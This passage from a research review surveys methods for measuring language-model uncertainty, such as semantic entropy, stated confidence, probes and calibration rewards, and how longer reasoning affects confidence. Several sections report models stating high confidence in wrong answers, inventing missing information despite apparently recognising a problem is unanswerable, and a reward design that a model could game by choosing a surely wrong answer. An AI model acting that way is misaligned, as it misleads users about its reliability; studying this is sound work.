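The main version of the method also uses token probabilities. It scores each sample by its average probability per token, adds up the scores in each group, and scales the totals so they sum to one. If the two matching answers score 0.8 and 0.7 and the others score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the groups get 50%, 20%, 17% and 13%, and the entropy falls to 1.78 bits. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions worked about equally well. Counting uses only the text, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

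Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions. Plain entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691.

The grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some samples gave the exact date and one gave only the year. The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. With computer code, though, most samples end up in one group because entailment models can't distinguish programs that behave differently. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing the results would make more sense.

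Two versions of a long text rarely have the same meaning as a whole because each contains many claims. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over each claim's questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required several extra answers per claim.

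Like any measure of disagreement, semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. The test sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a higher temperature might have produced more disagreement. But Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not for systematic ones.

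### Agreement among final answers

A simpler measure is the share of samples that give the same final answer. If a program can match the answers exactly, this measure needs no entailment model.

Agreement is the share of samples that match a particular answer, while entropy measures how spread out all the samples for a question are. If five samples split into groups of 3 and 2, or into groups of 3, 1 and 1, the leading answer has 60% agreement either way, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first split and 1.37 bits for the second. If the user sees an answer that matches only one of the five samples, its agreement is 20%, but the entropy is the same whichever answer the user sees. Agreement is therefore the more natural measure for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

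The exact formula makes little difference in practice. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 measures that use only a model's text. It tested two open Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three sets of open questions and one multiple-choice set, with 500 questions from each. On the open questions, the eleven measures that compare samples had average AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. Semantic entropy scored 0.761, and the highest score went to SelfCheckGPT, which measures how well the other samples support the answer given.

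All of them used five samples, which allow only seven different values of count-based entropy, so many questions get the same score. Drawing more samples generally improved the ranking in Wang and Zhang's tests. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number from 5 to 25 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The ranking hardly changed, but calibration improved up to about ten samples. Five to ten samples is a reasonable choice, though the compute needed depends on the model. Ten short factual answers take little, whereas ten runs of a reasoning model that writes 3,000 tokens each time generate 30,000 tokens.

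Samples can also disagree when all of them are right. If someone asks for the name of a moon of Jupiter, "Io" and "Europa" are both correct, but agreement and entropy will both suggest doubt. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies such questions and describes measures including weighted agreement, which gives more weight to samples where the model states higher confidence. Suppose three samples give one answer with 90%, 80% and 70% confidence, and two give another with 60% and 50%. The first answer has 60% of the votes but 240/350, or 69%, of the weighted votes.

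Some methods change the question slightly instead of repeating it. One measure in Wang and Zhang's comparison used the original question and four rewordings, and did about as well as repeating the same question (0.776). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) presented the same table in four formats and found that agreement across them was about as informative as agreement among five ordinary samples. For multiple-choice questions, *Second Guess* (2026) adds an "I don't know" option and checks whether the model keeps its answer. This worked on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including fine-tuned models for which entropy-based methods became less reliable.

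### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model for its confidence. This adds only a few tokens and needs no special access, but models tend to give very high numbers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Of the replies with a readable confidence, 80.7% gave the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. The software could not read a confidence in 9.6% of replies. The average AUROC was 0.60, and larger models had the same problems.

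The way of asking matters a good deal. Wang and Zhang compared four ways on the open questions. For calibration error, lower is better.

| What the model reports | AUROC, one run | AUROC, five runs | Calibration error, one run | Calibration error, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "I am not very sure", which software converts to numbers | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |
| One number for its answer | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
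| Two candidate answers, with a number for each | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |

With the last method, a model might answer "Canberra 70%, Sydney 20%, none of the above 10%". Wang and Zhang suggest that this helps because the model has to compare alternatives and can assign its remaining probability to "none of the above". A single run of this method did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples (0.771 against 0.761).

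For the five-run columns, the model stated its confidence in each of its five answers. The method averaged that confidence within each group of matching answers and chose the answer with the highest average. With the same number of runs, this beat every measure that only compared samples. For anyone who already draws five samples, asking for confidence in each is probably worthwhile.

However, averaging can make an accurate model seem underconfident. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the questions correctly on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. Its single confidence estimate had a calibration error of 0.010, but averaging over five samples raised the error to 0.108. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray samples pulled the confidence down.

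Stated confidence does much worse in some other tests. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about tables, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.75. The models, questions and prompts all differ from Wang and Zhang's, so it isn't clear which difference explains the worse result for stated confidence. A prompt that works for trivia may not work for tables. The newest commercial model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5-mini.

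Making the model consider every option helps in estimating its confidence on multiple-choice questions. In Wang and Zhang's tests on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.692. The best method, T3, had 0.858. In T3, the model writes an explanation for each option and then compares them. But DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 66% of the questions right this way, compared with 78% when it answered normally, perhaps because some explanations for wrong options were persuasive. It may be safer to let the model answer first and use the explanations only to estimate confidence.

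### Asking whether the answer is true

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The score, usually written P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True". Next-token probability is a sensible measure here because the whole reply is one token.

In the version of P(True) that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first sees the other sampled answers and up to 20 examples with known verdicts. This takes at least as much compute as semantic entropy, and its average AUROC was lower, at 0.698. It seemed to improve with model size, though, and newer results partly support this. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, P(True) averaged 0.71 and matched the best sampling method in the largest models. In *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues tested five measures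 on small models that write code, and P(True) with several samples was the most closely related to correctness. However, on questions about tables, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.57 with Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model.

P(True) requires access to token probabilities and a model that gives its verdict without reasoning first, because a chain of thought would usually determine the verdict before the model writes it. Without the probabilities, a developer could ask for the verdict several times and count how often the model judges the answer true, though this takes more runs. With either method, a model that has learned a misconception may well judge it true.

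### Probes that read internal activations

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program, often just a weighted sum, that learns to predict something from them. Once trained, it adds very little computation to each answer. But it needs access to the network's internals, which companies don't give to customers of their commercial models.

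A probe trained on answers that people or software have marked as right or wrong may detect errors that the model makes consistently. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92 on TruthfulQA questions, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy on the same questions.

But such probes often do badly on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on each model's final activations. The probes' average AUROC was 0.687, and they did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a similar probe on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its AUROC was 0.55 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.53 on six other sets. A probe trained on one collection of misconceptions may also fail to detect others.

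A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Jannik Kossen and colleagues developed such probes in 2024 to get the benefit of repeated sampling with only one pass through the network. Training them requires many sampled answers, but not knowing which answers are correct. However, a probe that imitates semantic entropy tends to miss the same errors semantic entropy does, which are those the model repeats consistently across samples.

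### When the first token is enough

Token-level uncertainty can match sampling if the answer is short and starts immediately. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, scale their probabilities to add up to one, and calculate

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

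where $H$ is the entropy in natural-logarithm units. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets. For comparison, they drew ten samples and counted how many had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer.

| Average AUROC | PopQA | TriviaQA | Answers generated per question |
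|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 1 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 11 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 1 |

First-token confidence scored higher than agreement in all six combinations of model and question set, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang conclude that it matches agreement rather than beats it. They didn't tune the sampling temperature, which can affect the ranking considerably.

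This is consistent with the reasons for distrusting next-token probabilities in general. When a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?" with a bare name, its first token usually determines which person it names, so little of the uncertainty at that token is about wording. There is also no chain of thought that has already settled the answer. The measure should do worse if a model asked for Australia's capital might begin with "Canberra", "It's" or "The", since three ways of naming the same city would raise the measured uncertainty. It should also do worse if two candidates start with the same token, such as John Adams and John Quincy Adams. Gabriel and Wang don't claim that it works for long answers or for falsehoods that the model is sure of.

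The score also isn't the probability that the answer is right. If a model is split evenly between two names, $H$ is 0.69 and the score is 0.85, even though the model gives each name a probability of only 0.5.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* reports tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average log probability per token matched or beat methods that needed training, at least on familiar kinds of question.

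An example in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) is not good evidence that token-level measures fail even on one-token answers, because its two results can't describe the same probabilities. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answers a multiple-choice question with "D" at an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples give D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal reports using a temperature of 0.7 in all the experiments, with a filter that keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. An entropy of 0.000 bits puts "D" above 99.9%, so the filter would remove every other letter and all five samples would be "D". The two measurements may have used different prompts or different positions in the text, but Mudgal doesn't explain the mismatch.

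### Turning a score into a percentage

Semantic entropy, first-token confidence and many other scores can rank answers but don't say how likely each one is to be right. Converting them takes a set of questions with known answers. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

where $s$ is the score, and $A$ and $B$ are the values that best fit the known results. Suppose the fit for semantic entropy gives $A = -1.5$ and $B = 2$. Five samples that all agree (0 bits) then correspond to 88%, a split of 4 and 1 (0.72 bits) to 72%, and groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1 (1.92 bits) to 29%. The 88% allows for the unanimous answers that are wrong, though the curve can't say which ones they are.

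The curve never changes the order of the scores, so it can't improve discrimination. Lamb and colleagues instead adjust the sampling temperature. They choose the single temperature that best fits the right answers to a set of practice questions, then sample at that temperature and group the answers as usual. Changing the temperature affects agreement between samples more on some questions than on others, so it can change the ranking as well as the calibration. The table gives the AUROC of count-based semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B.

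| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

Earlier papers on semantic entropy used temperatures of 1 and 0.5, so they may have underestimated the method. Lamb and colleagues also tried learning a separate temperature for each token. This generally did worse, which they attribute to its adapting too closely to words that carry little meaning.

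The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and only short answers. The method also requires control over the temperature, which GPT-6 with reasoning and Claude Fable 5.2 don't offer. With those models, a builder can only convert the finished score. Either kind of correction may stop working if real questions differ from the practice questions.

### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

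Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a right answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence matters:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36, the highest possible. In general, stating the true chance $p$ of being right gives an average reward of $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the average reward is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

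Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% would earn an average reward of −0.07, while an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0. The model could therefore increase its reward by replacing its best answer with one that is certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model had reason to be unsure.

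| | Ordinary reward | Reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration on HotpotQA became almost perfect, with little loss of accuracy. On the other questions, the calibration error of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still too large for a reader to take the percentages literally. A separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the answers came close on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but it requires running a second model.

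On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens ranked answers slightly better than the trained confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69), but its calibration error was 0.36. Its AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other question sets. Token probabilities after reasoning can therefore help rank answers on some tasks, even when they are far too high.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the uncertainty they would measure by sampling several answers. For each training question, they sampled answers, measured how much the meanings varied, and used Platt scaling to convert the result to a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. The model writes its answer first and estimates the uncertainty in a separate step, so this training doesn't affect the answers.

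On factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a version trained with a Brier reward. The Brier version ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.33 for the Brier version, but both had an AUROC of only 0.67. The trained model needs no extra samples when it answers a question. But in training, an error that the model makes every time has the same target as a right answer that it gives every time, so training does not teach it to tell them apart.

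Both experiments used a single small open model. They show that training can make a model's reported uncertainty much more accurate, but customers of a commercial model have to rely on whatever training its developer chose.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends mainly on the form of the answer and how much access the builder has to the model. The table lists a first measure to try in each situation. A measure can rank the model's answers without known answers or training, unless the table lists these as requirements. But if readers will rely on a percentage, the builder always has to check it against known results.

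| Situation | Measure to try first | What it requires | Extra cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers from an open model that replies at once | First-token confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | Varied openings, confident falsehoods |
| Numbers or other answers that a program can match | Agreement among final answers | Text only | 5 to 10 full runs | Errors that the model repeats |
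| Answers in free-form sentences | Semantic entropy by counting | Text and an entailment model | 5 to 10 full runs, plus comparisons | Repeated errors, mistakes in grouping |
| Commercial model, budget for one run | Percentages for several candidates and "none of the above" | Text only | A short list | Very uneven results between tasks |
| Commercial model, budget for several runs | The same percentages, averaged within groups of matching answers | Text only | About 5 full runs | Too much doubt on easy questions |
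| Multiple-choice questions | An explanation for each option, then a comparison | Text only | Several short texts | Can lead the model to a worse choice |
| Many similar questions to an open model | A probe trained on marked answers | Activations and known answers | Almost none | Unfamiliar questions |
| A model that the builder can train | Training with a reward for accurate confidence | Parameters, known answers and computing power | A short report | Weaker calibration on new tasks |
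| Questions that invite common misconceptions | A reliable source, or a different model | Search or a second model | A search or another run | Errors that both models share |

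## What longer reasoning does to the model's confidence

A model that reasons for longer may get more answers right without getting better at telling which answers are right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but its confidence is still useless for finding the mistakes. Some of the disagreement in the research comes from this difference between calibration and discrimination.

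*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports this pattern in long answers. Reasoning raised precision (the share of the content that was right) by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but it lowered the AUROC by 23.3%. A statistical analysis attributed the better calibration to the higher precision and found no significant further effect of reasoning.

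### Better confidence with the same accuracy

The strongest evidence that reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates, and not only its accuracy, comes from questions on which accuracy hardly changes. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary models built on the same base. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places, so one model's results are probably a copying error. Without them, the count is 27 of 30.

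On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 72.7% right and the ordinary Qwen model got 71.8%. The reasoning model's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model, which put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. The two models were closer on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.782 against 0.769), so in this pair reasoning mostly brought the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. In another pair, built on GLM-4, reasoning also raised AUROC substantially, from 0.675 to 0.777.

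Yoon and colleagues then cut off the chains of thought at every tenth of their length and asked the models for an answer and a confidence at each point. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as their chains went on, but the ordinary models' confidence did not. Adding "Wait" to make the reasoning models continue past their normal end did not reliably improve the accuracy of their confidence further.

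### Two studies that found overconfidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found the opposite on a different task. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many findings in their reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 sentences in these reports and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them. The model's guesses were 6% overconfident on average with no reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

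These figures measure how confident the model thought the scientists were. A model could overestimate the scientists' certainty and still accurately judge its own chance of guessing the right label. The result matters for someone who asks a model how settled a scientific claim is, because longer reasoning made the science seem more settled than it was.

The model guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly with no reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% at the best small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Letting it search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. This is plausible, but the model might also have found the original sentence online with its label attached.

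In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how confident they were in their answers to five sets of questions, at three depths of reasoning. Averaged over the models and question sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose by more.

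On questions a model got wrong at every depth, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between the lowest and highest depth. This result partly follows from how the questions were selected. If every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so any rise in confidence increases the error. Suppose deeper reasoning raises a model's average confidence from 60% to 65% on the questions it always gets wrong, and from 80% to 90% on those it always gets right. Calibration gets worse on the first group, although the model's confidence now separates the two groups better.

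The finding still has some value, because a model that recognised its mistakes would have become less confident on those questions. Mei and colleagues also found that, across all the questions, deeper reasoning moved more answers into the top confidence bands, while accuracy within some of those bands fell. This warning sign doesn't depend on the selection.

### Problems with many solutions

In some tasks, longer reasoning lowers confidence and makes it more accurate. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to list every valid solution to a problem, such as every course timetable without a clash or every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. They compared the models' stated confidence with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model found. Models with short chains of thought had calibration errors above 0.78. The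 error was at least 18% lower for models with long chains. It fell below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the open models.

Most of these comparisons involve different models, for example GPT-4o-mini for short chains and o4-mini for long ones, so length isn't the only difference. In a better test, Guan and colleagues interrupted the long chains after set numbers of reflection rounds. More rounds raised recall and lowered confidence, which brought the two closer together.

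Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from the model rating whether the answers it listed are correct rather than whether the list is complete. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about subsets, 86% of those it listed were right, but it found only 21% of all the valid ones. Its calibration error of 0.68 implies an average confidence of roughly 90%, which is close to the first percentage and far above the second. A builder who needs to know whether a list is complete should ask the model about that explicitly.

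### Newer models

Tests of more recent commercial models also gave mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) evaluated the GPT-5 family with the Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate forecasts, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they attempted each problem. The later estimate was often better. But on logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, so after working through the problems it was worse at judging which ones it had solved. Confidence on trivia questions changed less.

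Two other studies asked models for a range of values instead of a percentage, and checked how often the true value fell inside it. In the forecasting test *QuantSightBench* (2026), more reasoning effort generally improved the ranges, though GPT-5.1 gained very little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models on estimates such as health statistics. More effort widened the ranges, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often, and they missed it far too often at every level of effort.

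Extra reasoning has not made high confidence a reliable sign of a right answer either. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) varied reasoning effort for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the models gave their wrong answers an average confidence above 91%.

### Whether reasoning can check the answer

One explanation for the conflict is that reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate when it gives the model a way to check its answer. For example, a model can check a timetable against the rules, but it can't work out an award winner's name by reasoning. This fits the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA. It also fits the study of factual questions by Zhao and colleagues, in which confidence in wrong guesses grew.

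Welch and colleagues' image experiments also support this explanation. They ran the same Qwen3-VL model with and without a chain of thought and measured how well three kinds of confidence identified the answers worth withholding. A score of 1 means the answers were ranked perfectly, and 0 means the ranking was no better than withholding answers at random. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

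| Questions | Accuracy | Agreement among ten samples | Model's verdict on its own answer | Answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.53 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.71 → 0.23 |
| General knowledge about a picture | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.24 |
| Expert-level questions | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.11 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.12 |
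| Mathematics with pictures | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.43 → 0.22 |

When reasoning raised accuracy, it also improved agreement and the model's own verdict. Both got much worse on pet breeds, where a verbal argument adds little to looking at the picture.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence got worse on logic problems, which are among the easiest questions to check, while the models tested by Yoon and colleagues improved on trivia, which seems impossible to check. In one of their examples, a model trying to name a figure from ancient Athens settled on Cleisthenes, recalled that he had also created the Council of 500, and considered and rejected Pericles. Its confidence rose and fell along the way. This suggests that a model can check a name it can't derive by comparing it with other things it knows, though it may have nothing to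 compare when the fact is isolated.

### Arguing for the first guess

Another explanation is that the model makes an early guess and then writes reasons to support it. Each added reason makes the model more confident, whether or not the guess was right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) turns this idea into a simple mathematical model, in which the first guess determines whether the answer is right and every later token is more likely to agree with the guess than to contradict it. In this model, confidence rises with the length of the reasoning while accuracy stays the same.

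The conclusion depends on the assumption that the model never changes its answer, and real models do. The experiment doesn't support the theory either. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning. From the least reasoning to the most, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 points to 25. The paper reports a calibration error of 0.015 for the longest reasoning, which is impossible because calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, which was 0.25. Only 574 of the 1,368 replies could be scored.

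Yoon and colleagues tested this more directly. They had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from a reasoning model's chains of thought, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. They then gave the edited chains back to the model and asked again for its answer and confidence. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed at 73%, but calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no chain of thought (0.150). The one-sided chains made the model overconfident, which the full chains had avoided by including alternatives and backtracking.

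The content of a reasoning chain matters more than its length. Fluency isn't a good guide to that content, because the text also gets more predictable in bad chains. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), Qwen 2.5's token-level uncertainty on GSM8K fell similarly along right and wrong chains, although the curves differed enough in places to help predict errors.

If a model is overconfident because its reasoning argues only one side, asking for objections should help. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and state its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. A neutral request to reconsider the confidence did not help on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident on review, so developers would need to test the method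 on the model they use.

### Stated, sampled and token-level confidence

The three kinds of confidence in the table also behave differently. The answer-token probability became a worse guide to whether the answer was correct on all four sets of questions, including the two where the model became more accurate. This is expected if the chain of thought has already determined the answer, as the theory about calibration and chains of thought also suggests.

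Welch and colleagues tested the cause on 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the chain mentioned the final answer. They blanked out every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The score for ranking answers rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the added confidence therefore came from the answer already appearing in the chain. Longer chains tended to have lower confidence, so length didn't explain the increase.

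Agreement among samples avoids this problem because each sample has its own chain. In a version of the model trained to reason, agreement scored 0.77 on mathematics with pictures, while the model's verdict on its own answer scored only 0.29. The verdict had scored 0.47 in the ordinary model, even though the ordinary model was much less accurate. For a model that reasons at length, agreement is the safer choice if the budget allows several runs, although it did badly on pet breeds.

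### Doubt inside the reasoning

Chains of thought often contain phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which look like signs that the answer is wrong. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 chains from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to mark which of nine behaviours each chain contained. Depending on the test, expressions of doubt appeared in 25% to 85% of chains from reasoning models and 4% to 28% of chains from ordinary models.

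Over all the chains, answers with admitted doubt were right less often, by 13.9 points for text questions and 16.1 for questions with images. But hard questions cause both doubt and mistakes, so Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. Admitted doubt made no detectable difference to the reasoning version's accuracy (0.6 points), while the ordinary version was right 9.4 points less often when it admitted doubt. Doubt in a reasoning model's chain may therefore help identify a hard question, but it is little help in deciding which of several attempts to trust.

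Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the behaviours most closely linked to right answers. Text answers that showed it were right 99.6% of the time, and the others 20.0%. These figures probably overstate how useful the signal would be in practice, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged whether the confidence was justified, and it was unlikely to say so if it knew the model's answer was wrong. A monitor in real use wouldn't have the correct answer.

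How much doubt a model expresses may be more informative than whether it expresses any. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) counted hedging words per 1,000 characters and adjusted for the model, the problem and the length of the chain. Wrong attempts contained more hedging than correct ones on a set of abstract pattern puzzles, but another task showed no significant difference.

Hedging words also affect the confidence a model reports. When Yoon and colleagues removed them from the reasoning chains on TriviaQA, calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. Without them, the model reported either 95% or 65% confidence for almost every answer, and the 95% answers were usually right. So the hedging words made its confidence lower and more realistic, but didn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

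The length of the reasoning chain is another possible sign of doubt. In *U-Space* (2026), the median chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the lengths overlapped too much to show whether a particular answer was wrong. Althoubi found that length separated right answers from wrong ones well on MATH-500, with AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models, and worked equally well for models without reasoning training. But when a rule fitted on one set of questions was used on another, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, so anyone who uses length as a warning has to fit the rule to their own questions.

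### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A model cannot answer some questions, however long it reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The right response is to ask for the weight. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, because information is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows the answer. Some are GSM8K problems with everything removed except the final question.

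In a comparison of two models trained to reason with the ordinary models they came from, reasoning training reduced abstention, meaning replies that declined to answer or pointed out the problem with the question, by an average of 24%. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the same training improved accuracy. The models often invented the information missing from the question. Their chains of thought expressed more doubt than their answers, which were still definite.

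Both of these models had learned from written examples of reasoning. The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models with a version released after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded answers a program could check. When the reasoning budget of s1.1, one of the reasoning models, rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

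Later research suggests that models can often detect that a problem can't be solved but don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had recognized a problem as unsolvable, even when they went on to answer it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes models that note a missing number within a few sentences of reasoning and then answer anyway. Ten training steps on a single problem of this kind made Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters much more likely to abstain. Their ability to detect the gap didn't change, but they ignored the gap almost ten times less often.

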